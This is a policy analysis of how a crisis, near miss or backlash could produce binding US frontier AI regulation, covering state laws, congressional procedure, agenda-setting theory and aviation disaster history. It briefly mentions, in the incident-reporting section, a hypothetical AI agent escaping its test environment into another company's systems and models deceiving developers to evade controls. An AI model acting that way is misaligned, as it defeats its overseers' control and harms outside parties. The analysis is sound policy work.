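# What could bring binding AI regulation in the United States: a crisis, a near miss or public backlash

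## What counts as binding AI regulation, and what exists now

As of December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Members of Congress have proposed several bills, but Congress has yet to enact a framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Three states have laws that fill part of the gap: California (SB 53), New York (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315).

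People who expect that to change, or want it to, tend to point to one of three causes. A crisis is sudden and serious harm from AI that the public and lawmakers learn of at the same time, and it could make inaction politically untenable. A near miss is an event that exposes a serious hazard but causes little or none of the harm it could have caused, and it could serve as a warning. A backlash is public opposition organised well enough to hurt politicians or companies, and it could lead to a law without any single event prompting it.

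### What makes a rule binding

Binding regulation consists of rules that the law requires companies to follow and that a public body or court can enforce. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company can break without legal penalty, though it may face bad press or complaints from officials.

A federal statute is the most durable form of binding AI regulation. Congress and the president make it, federal agencies and the Justice Department enforce it, and only a later statute or a court that finds it unconstitutional can undo it. Congress can also use a statute to authorize a federal agency to issue regulations, called agency rules, which bind companies much as a statute does. The agency enforces its rules and can rewrite them by repeating the rulemaking procedure. Congress can cancel them, and a court can strike them down if the agency exceeded its authority.

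An executive order is the president's instruction to the executive branch. It applies to private companies only where a statute or a contract already gives the government some power over them, and courts can block it or the next president can revoke it. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes two federal actions of 2026, one voluntary and one binding. The first was an executive order calling for a programme, under the National Security Agency, to evaluate the hacking abilities of frontier models before release. Developers could decline to take part. The second came on June 12, when the administration used its export-control powers to forbid the AI company Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public altogether. Bullock calls the legal authority potentially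 questionable and objects that the company got no due process, but the order was binding and required no new AI law. The government could already halt a model, although developers had no rule they could read in advance.

Courts also make binding law, after the fact. Someone injured by a product can sue, and if they win, the company must pay. The prospect of more judgments then acts as a rule for the rest of the industry, enforced by the people who are injured. A higher court can reverse the judgment, and a legislature can change the liability rules for future cases.

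A state's legislature and governor make state law, and its attorney general usually enforces it. The legislature can repeal a state law, Congress can override it, and a court can strike it down. One ground for striking it down is the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from placing excessive burdens on trade across state lines. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) argues that proposals in California and New York risked violating this doctrine. The essay was written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, before a governor had signed any of the three state laws, so it is best read as a preview of the argument a lawsuit might make. A president cannot repeal a state law by objecting to it. Six months after President Trump warned states not to regulate AI, the Associated Press found in *Trump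 tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) that they were increasingly doing so.

Local ordinances are the lowest level of binding regulation. A city council or county board passes them, local officials enforce them through permits and fines, and the council can repeal them. The state can also, in effect, repeal them by taking away the local power to regulate. Two of the three frontier AI laws limit local power in this way. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of SB 53 in the legal archive AGORA, cancels any local rule adopted since January 1, 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) makes the regulation of frontier models an exclusive power of the state.

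### Four hard cases

**State law can make a company's safety framework binding.** A safety framework explains how a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it does about the results. The major developers first wrote these documents voluntarily, but SB 53 now requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, or face a civil penalty. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the law therefore does more than require disclosure. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), objected that the law sets no minimum standard, so a company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks, or drop an awkward commitment by publishing a new version.

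Both readings are correct. The statute requires a company to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, but it doesn't let the state reject that justification. Bullock cites the current example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies by publishing a framework that describes its practices in cursory and general terms. The framework is still binding regulation, although the company chooses most of its requirements.

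**A government deadline with no statute behind it is a request.** Suppose a senior official announces that AI companies must submit their models for testing by a certain date, but cites no legal authority. A company that misses the date has broken no law, and no court could fine it. The deadline may still work, because the government buys software and controls exports, and can use those powers to penalize refusal, as the June order against Anthropic illustrates. If it does, the binding act is the export order or the cancelled purchase, which the company can challenge in court.

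**A condition in a federal contract** legally binds the company that signs it. If the company breaks the condition, the government can withhold payment, end the contract or sue. But the company accepts the condition in exchange for business, and a competitor that sells nothing to the government isn't bound by it, so the condition doesn't regulate the industry as a whole. It could still displace part of a state law, because SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

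**A local ban on data centers** is binding regulation of AI's infrastructure. A builder who ignores it will not get a permit, and a court can stop the work. The ban governs land use and the power, water and noise that come with a large building. A developer that cannot build in one county can train the same model in another and take on no new duty about how it tests or releases that model, so a protest movement could win many such bans without producing any rule about AI models. The California and Illinois clauses against local AI rules probably don't block such bans, because a zoning decision about a building is neither a rule on catastrophic risk nor a regulation of frontier models.

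### What the three state laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that it be amended. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, the act was initially quite different from California's, but the amendment, which became law in March 2026, brought the two into line. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, becoming the third state to impose such duties on large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's centre on regulation, considers the three laws intentionally coordinated.

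The key definitions in the texts do match almost word for word. A frontier model is one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). A large frontier developer is a company that builds such models and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the duties fall only on these large developers. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

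The core duties also match. A large developer must publish a framework covering ten topics, including how it sets danger thresholds, protects unreleased models from theft and handles risks from using its own models internally. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and how outsiders were involved in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about any of this. Some of the wording differs. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, unlike California's law, requires a description "in detail".

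| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time to report if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
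| Registration with the state | No | Yes, renewable every two years | Yes, renewable every year |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Illinois can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing registration. A $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. None of the acts gives injured people a new right to sue over a violation, but each leaves their existing rights intact.

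The definition of a critical safety incident could affect whether a near miss changes the law, because it determines which events developers must report. A developer must report the theft or loss of control of a model only if it caused death or bodily injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The only category that includes harmless events covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke out of its test environment, entered another company's systems and injured nobody, its developer might well not have to report it to the state. Reports are exempt from public-records laws. The public will get only yearly summaries with the names removed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029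 in Illinois.

Of the three laws, Illinois's goes furthest beyond asking companies to describe themselves, because it requires an audit. Each year, an outside auditor with access to unredacted documents must report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework and disclosure rules. The auditor checks whether the company did what it said it would do, but does not have to judge whether those commitments were adequate. Bullock still expects problems, because the developer hires and pays the auditor, which rewards auditors for being easy to deal with, and because the act gives no agency explicit power to write detailed standards for them. The act partly addresses the conflict of interest by barring auditors with a financial interest in the company and forbidding payment that depends on the result, but a company can still choose the most lenient of several qualified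 firms.

Supporters defend the light touch as deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as a way to avoid both acting too early, which may entrench the wrong practices, and acting too late, which leaves people exposed. Under this approach, the state lets companies design their own precautions, collects evidence and legislates again once it knows more. The report lists fuller information on serious incidents among the things California still needs to secure. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally wary of regulation. It also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

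Enforcement is only now taking shape. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, 2026, and the state has opened registration ahead of the January deadline, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A day later, Newsom proposed much stronger powers for California. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) lists emergency authority to shut AI down, baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. These proposals are a fair list of what SB 53 leaves out.

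### How a federal bill becomes law

The state laws already have some national effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. Only Congress can make a standard legally binding in all fifty states.

A member of the House or the Senate introduces a federal bill, which then goes to a committee, a smaller group of members responsible for the subject. The committee can hold hearings, rewrite the bill, send it onward or ignore it. Most bills go no further. The House can pass a bill by a simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can usually hold up a bill by refusing to let debate end, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending debate takes 60 of the 100 senators, so a bill with 55 supporters can fail without a final vote. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president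 can then sign or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. A federal law may override state or local law on the same subject, which is called preemption. Congress can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, or forbid them to add anything.

After the November elections, Democrats are due to control both chambers of Congress from January (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), while President Trump keeps the veto. Preemption divides people who agree that a federal law is needed. Knapp, who lobbies for such a law at the Alliance for Secure AI, fears that this one dispute will block measures with much broader support (Knapp 2026, *Congress needs an AI framework now*).

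The states have partly prepared for federal rules. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. All three acts also let a developer meet some state duties by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state has approved it. In California and New York, this option covers incident reporting. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as its own.

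## How public attention turns into law

Congress never has time for every problem people bring to it. Political scientists have tried to explain which problems lawmakers take up and why only some of those lead to laws. Much of their evidence comes from energy, transport, health and the environment, but people who expect a disaster or a public revolt to lead to AI regulation also rely on some version of these theories, usually an optimistic one.

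### Problems, proposals and politics

John Kingdon set out the best-known theory of how public attention turns into law in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy. He described three processes, or streams, that run more or less independently. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review of the research for the Brookings Institution, summarises all three. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem that government should solve. In the policy stream, analysts and other specialists work out proposals, and the strongest are technically sound and easy to carry out. The politics stream consists of elections, shifts in the public mood and pressure from interest groups.

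A major new law becomes possible when the three come together. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in a book on his framework, call it an often fleeting opportunity. While the window is open, a policy entrepreneur, someone who has put time and reputation into a proposal, must connect it to the problem and to the politicians. Legislators, lobbyists, academics and bereaved parents can all do this.

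Suppose a state has no law requiring carbon monoxide alarms in rented homes. Faulty boilers kill a few tenants each winter, one or two at a time, and few people notice. A fire-safety engineer has drafted a short bill requiring landlords to install alarms and has calculated the cost. The bill stalls because landlords object and the chair of the housing committee sides with them. Then the chair loses an election, and a month later a leak kills a family of five. Reporters ask every legislator what they intend to do. The engineer takes the draft to the new chair that week, and it passes in the spring.

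The new chair would have had no reason to put alarms ahead of other business without the five deaths. If there had been no draft, the committee might have held a hearing and ordered a study, and reporters would have moved on before it was finished. Under the old chair, the committee might have responded to the same deaths with condolences and done nothing more. The draft could also have gone unused if the engineer had retired.

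This kind of story is easy to tell about any law after it passes, because there is nearly always a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood to point to. Signé notes the complaint that the framework is too flexible to test. In response, some researchers have proposed factors to measure in advance, such as whether a proposal is affordable and technically feasible, whether the governing party treats the issue as its own, and how much organised opposition there is.

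Kingdon also concentrated on how issues reach the agenda, but many issues go no further. Later researchers therefore split the policy window in two, as Signé explains. During the agenda window, supporters connect a proposal to a problem. During the decision window, they have to collect the votes, and vetoes and the number of seats each party holds start to matter. For a federal AI bill, the main obstacles are the Senate filibuster and the president's veto. An event can easily open the agenda window without removing either obstacle, so a hearing or a new bill is weak evidence that a law will follow.

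### What makes an event a focusing event

The political scientist Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), studied the events that push a problem to the front of the queue. His definition of a potential focusing event has five conditions:

1. The event is sudden, so nobody has time to get used to it.
2. It is relatively rare. Road deaths kill many people, but they happen every day.
3. It does harm, or it reveals that greater harm is possible in the future.
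4. The harm falls on a particular place or group of people, who can then speak as victims.
5. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time, so officials and companies can't settle on their own account of it first.

Birkland calls the event "potential" because nobody can know beforehand whether it will hold people's attention. The third condition matters most for near misses. A crisis meets it through harm that people can see, but a near miss can meet it only through what it reveals, which somebody has to explain to people who have lost nothing.

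A slow trend, such as rising electricity prices or a gradual loss of jobs, does not meet the first condition. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* similarly distinguishes fast-burning crises from creeping ones. A trend can still lead to a law, but people don't all start paying attention to it on the same day, so campaigners have to make do with statistics or wait for a dramatic case.

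A scandal exposes wrongdoing that may be years old, and it gives public anger an obvious target. Pepper Culpepper of Oxford and Taeku Lee of Harvard have found that corporate scandals often mobilise the public against big business, as they discuss in the Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*. Whether this leads to policy change is mixed, especially in the United States. In the European Center for Populism Studies' *Populism Is Democracy's Way of the People Telling Elites to 'Listen Harder'*, Culpepper explains that scandals matter because organised business tends to win when few people are watching. A scandal draws public attention and releases anger that had already built up.

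A whistleblower may warn of harm that hasn't happened yet, based on inside knowledge that the company can dispute. Signé describes research on "problem brokers", who persuade others that a problem exists without necessarily offering a solution. Whistleblowers fit this role well. They can also make a hidden near miss public, which could matter for AI because the state laws may not require developers to report such incidents.

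### Why organised groups matter

Birkland compared the political aftermath of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that even a severe event does not automatically open a policy window. According to Signé's summary of Birkland's 1998 work, the effect depends on how interested the public already was, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. The effects of such focusing events also vary over time and between policy areas, according to the encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*.

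In the weeks after a disaster, a committee needs witnesses, an explanation of what went wrong and a draft bill. An established group can supply all three. If nobody does, legislators can vote for relief money and consider the matter closed.

The AI industry also organises, and may be better prepared. Signé cites research by Khanal and colleagues that describes large technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs" active in all three streams. They can draw attention to some AI problems rather than others, present their own products as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. The other side has been divided. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) warned that researchers worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those worried about much more capable future systems could weaken each other by competing for the same policymakers. They also thought the opportunity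 to shape AI policy was closing because positions would harden. Their evidence was a handful of cases from other technologies. In one, scientists agreed on a common argument against missile defences and helped prepare the way for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

### Long stability, then sudden change

Many policies barely change for decades, even if policy windows open fairly often. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones attribute this to a "policy monopoly", in which a small circle of officials, legislators and companies controls both how people understand an issue and which institution decides it. Policy changes only slightly from year to year while the circle keeps control, but it can change a great deal in a short time if outsiders break that control. The theory is called punctuated equilibrium, after a similar pattern that some biologists see in evolution.

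Baumgartner and Jones's leading example is nuclear power. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their later book, they wrote that Americans in 1955 expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter", and that two decades later they were just as firmly convinced it was dangerous. This overstates how far opinion had moved. In *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, Kahn (2007) cites polling in which 57% of respondents still favoured building more nuclear plants in the month before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Still, nuclear power's image was already contested before the accident.

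Outsiders often gain influence over policy by moving the decision to a different body. An industry with allies in one agency or committee may have none in a courtroom or on a county board. In a passage reproduced in *Subsystem collapse*, Baumgartner and Jones argue that such a change of venue can lead to dramatic reversals of policy. Signé notes that campaigners seeking a friendlier venue may go from local to federal government or from the legislature to the courts. Supporters of frontier AI rules who got no statute from Congress have already done this, obtaining laws in California, New York and Illinois. Companies that want a federal law to override those state laws are also seeking a friendlier venue, by moving the decision from the states to Congress.

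Baumgartner and Jones give good reason not to treat a long quiet period as proof that nothing will happen. But their theory can't predict when the quiet will end, and a forecaster could use it to excuse almost any failed prediction of imminent change.

### How long attention lasts

In his 1972 article "Up and Down with Ecology", Anthony Downs described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" that public interest in a problem usually follows. First, a bad condition exists, but few people notice it. Second, the public discovers the problem with alarm and is very enthusiastic about solving it quickly. Third, people realise how much money a solution would take, or what sacrifices it would require from those who benefit from the way things are. Fourth, interest gradually declines. Fifth, the issue gets only occasional attention, though usually more than it had before the alarm.

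Peters and Hogwood (1985) pointed out in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* that Downs never made clear whether government acts before or after the public realises the costs. The timing matters because if Congress acts while the public is still enthusiastic, it may create an agency with a budget, staff and people who depend on it, and these don't disappear when the public loses interest. If Congress is still debating when people notice the costs, the bill may die, which suggests that campaigners should hurry.

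Peters and Hogwood tested the cycle by counting changes to federal organisations, such as the creation, replacement or abolition of a bureau. They found 2,071 such changes from 1933 to 1982. Nearly every policy area had at least one clear peak decade. In environmental policy, 67% of the activity took place in the 1970s, which they extended into 1982. Peaks came either while public concern was at its highest or just afterwards. In the five areas where they could make the comparison, activity was on average 66% greater after the peak than before it.

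This supports Downs's claim that issues don't sink back to where they started. But as Peters and Hogwood acknowledged, a government can rename or merge bureaus without changing what they do. Data grouped by decade also can't show whether a particular burst of public concern caused a particular reform. Kahn's figures on individual disasters give a better idea of how fast attention fades. He counted articles in the *New York Times* and found that coverage of a disaster fell to nothing within about three years. Three Mile Island was mentioned in 52 hearings in the Congress of 1979–80 and in only three in the Congress of 1987–88.

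### Who pays and who benefits

The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. He used the term entrepreneurial politics for laws that impose costs on a small group for the benefit of a large one, as Sociopedia explains. The lecture slide *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* gives the closing of loopholes as an example. The few who would lose have a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while each of the many who would gain has too little at stake to bother following the bill. Such a law therefore needs an entrepreneur who can make the public care, if only for a while, and speak for people who won't organise themselves.

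Rules on frontier AI fit this description closely. Most duties in the state laws fall on the largest developers, while everyone benefits from a somewhat lower chance of catastrophe. A ban on a particular data center is different because the neighbours, who would avoid the noise and construction, also have a concentrated interest. Wilson called this kind of conflict between two organised sides interest-group politics. The industry's opponents don't need a disaster to get people to attend a meeting.

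Wilson developed the theory in the concluding chapter of *The Politics of Regulation*, a 1980 collection of case studies of nine regulatory programmes. In *Models of Regulation*, a review of the book, DeLong noted that Wilson admitted having no particular system for choosing the agencies. The cases can show that the mechanism is plausible, but not how often this kind of law passes without an entrepreneur, or how often an entrepreneur tries and fails.

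### Do disasters change how Congress votes?

Kahn's 2007 paper tests more directly whether disasters produce regulation. He chose five shocks that received heavy coverage between 1978 and 1989: the toxic waste at Love Canal, the accident at Three Mile Island, the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. He then collected House members' votes on 380 environmental measures from 1973 to 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, had selected for its annual scorecard. Fifteen of these votes came soon after one of the shocks and dealt with the same subject.

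The method compares each member with himself or herself. In simplified form, Kahn estimated:

chance of a pro-environment vote = the member's usual tendency + the tendency in that year + *B* × (1 if the measure is tied to a disaster, otherwise 0) + the member's ideology

Kahn found that a disaster made legislators 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the pro-environment side, compared with their votes on other environmental measures in the same year. They were also 2.1 points more likely to miss the vote, against an average absence rate of 9.8%. Kahn suspects that some opponents of regulation stayed away to avoid giving a future challenger campaign material.

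Kahn's explanation is that disasters change which bills come to a vote. In his data, the average sponsor of a disaster-related measure voted with environmentalists 73% of the time, compared with 57% for the average sponsor of an ordinary environmental measure. In the smaller set of votes for which he knew the sponsor, *B* was −3.3 points. Once he allowed for the sponsor's voting record, it shrank to −0.7, too small to distinguish from zero. Environmentalists seem to have used disasters to propose stronger measures, and lost moderates as a result. "Environmental disasters polarize the Congress; they're not uniting Congress," Kahn said in *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), a summary for general readers.

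The effect varied widely around that average. Members were 15.1 percentage points more likely to vote with the environmentalists on Love Canal measures, and 27 points less likely on Chernobyl ones. It also varied with the share of a member's campaign contributions that came from corporations. Kahn estimated that a member who received no corporate contributions became 5.7 points more likely to support a disaster-related measure. Every additional 10 percentage points in the corporate share lowered that by 7.5 points, so a member who got a tenth of their contributions from corporations would have become 1.8 points less likely to support it.

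A law can pass comfortably after a disaster even if it has fewer supporters than usual, so Kahn's results on how members voted don't show that disasters make new laws less likely. His sample also leans towards contested votes, because the scorecard normally leaves out nearly unanimous ones. After Three Mile Island, for example, the House voted 350 to 10 for more money to train on-site nuclear inspectors, but the scorecard didn't count that vote. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, members fought over amendments and then passed the liability bill by 375 to 5. The two chambers had been deadlocked on liability since 1975.

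Fifteen votes is also a small sample, and they all come from the House. A more serious problem is that Kahn picked disasters that had already become national sensations. He mentions a 1986 chemical spill in Basel that killed huge numbers of fish in the Rhine and got little coverage by comparison, but his study includes no such cases. We therefore can't use it to estimate how often a disaster leads to legislation, or to determine whether the laws that followed these five would have passed a few years later anyway. Counts of hearings and articles have the same limitation, because they show that people in Washington were paying attention but not whether that attention led to a law.

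### What to expect from each pathway

These theories fit a **crisis** best. In Kingdon's account, it would open a policy window, and legislators could copy text already in state laws and several federal bills, an advantage many policy areas lack. Downs's cycle and Kahn's counts suggest that supporters would have perhaps two years before attention faded. Birkland's work suggests that blame could be a weak point for supporters, because an AI company could argue that a careless user or a hostile government caused the harm. Kahn's results also imply that legislators who have waited years for an opening may push for their strongest bill and lose moderates, which would make a Senate filibuster easier.

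A **near miss** is much less likely to lead to law. It has no victims, the company may know about it long before anyone else, and the public's interest in prevention remains diffuse. Its most likely effect is in the policy stream, where specialists can use the details to write better proposals. Getting one through Congress would take an unusually capable policy entrepreneur or an already organised group, and possibly a second, more harmful event.

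**Backlash** works through the politics stream and needs no single event to start it. It may also outlast Downs's cycle, since people who live next to a data center are reminded of it every day. Baumgartner and Jones would expect opponents to look for sympathetic venues, and Wilson's argument suggests they will do best where their interests are concentrated, as in local fights over land, water and power. It is much less certain that their anger will carry over to the testing of AI models. Signé cites a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media influenced what policymakers paid attention to, but only when people were discussing the economics of AI rather than its ethics.

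## Disasters in aviation, chemicals and nuclear power, and the laws that followed

In most of the aviation, chemical and nuclear cases, somebody had worked out the main remedy before the disaster. Some of the history does fit the pattern that people who expect a disaster to bring AI regulation often have in mind, in which a plane crashes, investigators find out why, and Congress passes a law. But after two well-known accidents, the explosion at West, Texas, and the Fukushima meltdowns, Congress passed no major safety law. All of these events were famous, so, like Kahn's five environmental shocks, they can't show how often a disaster leads to a statute, but they can show what the successful laws had in common.

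### The Grand Canyon collision and the Federal Aviation Act

On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both crews had left the controlled airways to fly more direct routes, where pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding each other. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's account, *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, a controller in Salt Lake City had reports that both planes were at 21,000 feet and due at the same navigation line at 10:31. The controller did not warn either crew and had no duty to do so.

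The danger was known before the crash. The United States had 80 midair collisions from 1950 through 1955, though none between two large airliners. Military and civilian aircraft used separate traffic control systems, and the civilian one had lost funding in the early 1950s. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower* shows that the government had already begun to respond. In December 1955, a group led by the financier William Barclay Harding recommended a major study of aviation facilities. President Eisenhower put Edward Curtis, a retired general, in charge of that study in February 1956, four months before the crash.

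The collision made Curtis hurry. He sent an interim report in April 1957 proposing a temporary board to begin modernising air traffic control, and Congress created the board that August, using almost exactly the wording he had drafted. His final report, in May 1957, called for a permanent and independent aviation agency. Yet the White House planned to wait until January 1959 to send Congress a bill for that agency.

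Two more collisions brought the date forward. An Air Force fighter hit an airliner near Las Vegas on April 21, 1958, killing 49 people. On May 20 a military training jet hit another airliner over Maryland, killing 12. The next day, Senator Mike Monroney of Oklahoma and the chairman of the House commerce committee introduced bills to create the agency. Harris, in *Federal Aviation Act (1958)*, notes that Monroney had criticised federal aviation policy for years and that some legislators had wanted to give the temporary board time to work. Fewer legislators wanted to wait after the Maryland collision. Senator Edward Thye still objected that the bill would "set up a dictator over all aviation operations", but both chambers passed it by voice vote, and Eisenhower signed it on August 23, 1958.

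The act gave a new Federal Aviation Agency, later renamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the power to write and enforce safety rules and to control the airspace for civilian and military aircraft. The older Civil Aeronautics Board continued to investigate accidents and regulate fares. Some risk of collision remained, and a military helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025.

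The crashes explain the law's timing more than its content. The arrival of commercial jets also set a deadline, independent of the crashes. Harris quotes a congressman who had favoured delay until he learned that the first commercial jet might be flying before Congress next met. Congress was slower to settle who would pay for the new system. By the summer of 1958 few people opposed an agency to prevent collisions, but many opposed a tax on airlines and private pilots. Eisenhower repeatedly asked Congress to make airspace users pay more of the cost through fuel taxes, but Congress put off a full settlement until 1970, according to the Eno Center for Transportation.

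### September 11 and airport security

The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. At the time, airlines hired private companies to screen passengers under FAA rules. Those rules did not prohibit knives with blades under four inches, according to The Center Square, so a screener could have followed them and still let a hijacker board with a small knife.

Congress nevertheless concentrated on the screeners, because people had been complaining about them for years. Kenneth Mead, the Transportation Department's inspector general, described the problems in *Statement Before the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States* (2003). His office had audited airport security since before 1996. Airlines typically gave the screening contract to the lowest bidder. Screeners got about 15 hours of training and could often have earned more at the airport's fast-food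 restaurants. At some companies, turnover reached 400% a year. Screeners frequently missed guns and mock explosives in tests.

Congress had tried to improve airport screening before the September 11 attacks. In 1996, after the loss of TWA Flight 800, it ordered the FAA to certify screening companies. The FAA published a preliminary proposal in 1997, withdrew it in 1998 and issued another in 2000. At a U.S. Senate hearing that year, a senator who had proposed the requirement complained that five years was too long to wait. The FAA was ready to issue the rule in the week of September 10, 2001.

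Airlines had also resisted matching every checked bag to a passenger on domestic flights, saying for years that it would bring air travel to a standstill. Mead told the commission that after the attacks, airlines that could choose between bag matching and other procedures chose bag matching, and air travel continued. Legislators may want to remember this when an industry predicts how much a safety rule will disrupt its business, although it is a single case and passengers in late 2001 were probably more patient than usual.

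The Senate passed a security bill by 100 votes to 0 on October 11, a month after the attacks, but there was serious disagreement over who should do the screening. The Senate wanted federal employees, while most supporters of the House bill wanted private contractors under federal supervision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack*, supporters of a federal workforce said that travellers would not trust a contractor system that had already failed. Opponents pointed to an FAA estimate of 28,000 employees at about $1.8 billion a year, and thought managers would find it harder to dismiss bad federal screeners. The Los Angeles Times' *Aviation Security Bill Clears U.S. Senate* reported that the White House expressed "serious concerns" about the Senate approach. The House Republican whip, Tom DeLay, promised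 to oppose it vehemently, according to PBS (2001).

The final bill mostly followed the Senate's version. It required federal employees to take over screening within a year at all but five airports, but allowed airports to apply to return to contractors later. The House approved it by 410 to 9 on November 16, as Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 444* records, and President Bush signed it three days later, 69 days after the attacks. The Aviation and Transportation Security Act also created the Transportation Security Administration, required airports to screen or match all checked bags within 60 days, and expanded the force of armed air marshals. The agency hired more than 60,000 screeners and met its November 2002 deadline for passenger screening.

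Birkland (2004), in *The World Changed Today*, concludes that the attacks created an opportunity to enact ideas that mostly existed already, with some real innovation in cockpit security. The dispute over airport screening fits that conclusion well. DeLay and the White House remained unconvinced that federal screeners were a good idea, but with the country afraid to fly, opponents accepted a compromise that they could probably have delayed for years in calmer times.

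### Colgan Air and the Boeing 737 MAX

Most disasters are smaller than September 11, and after those it matters more who keeps asking for a law. On February 12, 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop operating as Continental Flight 3407 stalled and crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and a man in the house. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the captain had responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up instead of pushing it down. He had failed several flight tests, and Colgan didn't know about all of them. Both pilots were probably tired, although the board couldn't determine how much that had mattered.

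The board had been asking for better rest rules for years. The FAA proposed some in 1995 but never finished them. The difference in 2009 was that relatives of the dead organised, travelled to Washington repeatedly, sat through hearings and became very hard to refuse. That October, the House passed a bill on pilot training and fatigue by 409 to 11. Disputes over a much larger FAA bill then delayed it, until members moved the safety provisions into a short-term extension of the FAA's legal authority, which Congress had to pass to keep the agency running normally. President Obama signed the extension on August 1, 2010.

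The act required first officers to hold the same class of licence as captains, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Previously a first officer could start with about 250. The act also ordered the FAA to write rest rules based on the science of fatigue, improve training for stalls, and build a database where airlines could see a pilot's failed tests. The FAA issued the rest rules at the end of 2011, leaving out cargo pilots, but didn't complete the database rule until 2021.

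The 1,500-hour requirement became the act's best-known provision, even though both Colgan pilots had flown well over 1,500 hours. The records database and stall training were much more relevant to the accident. Regional airlines have since blamed the hours requirement for pilot shortages and tried to loosen it, most recently in the negotiations over the 2024 FAA law. The families returned to defend it, and Congress left it unchanged.

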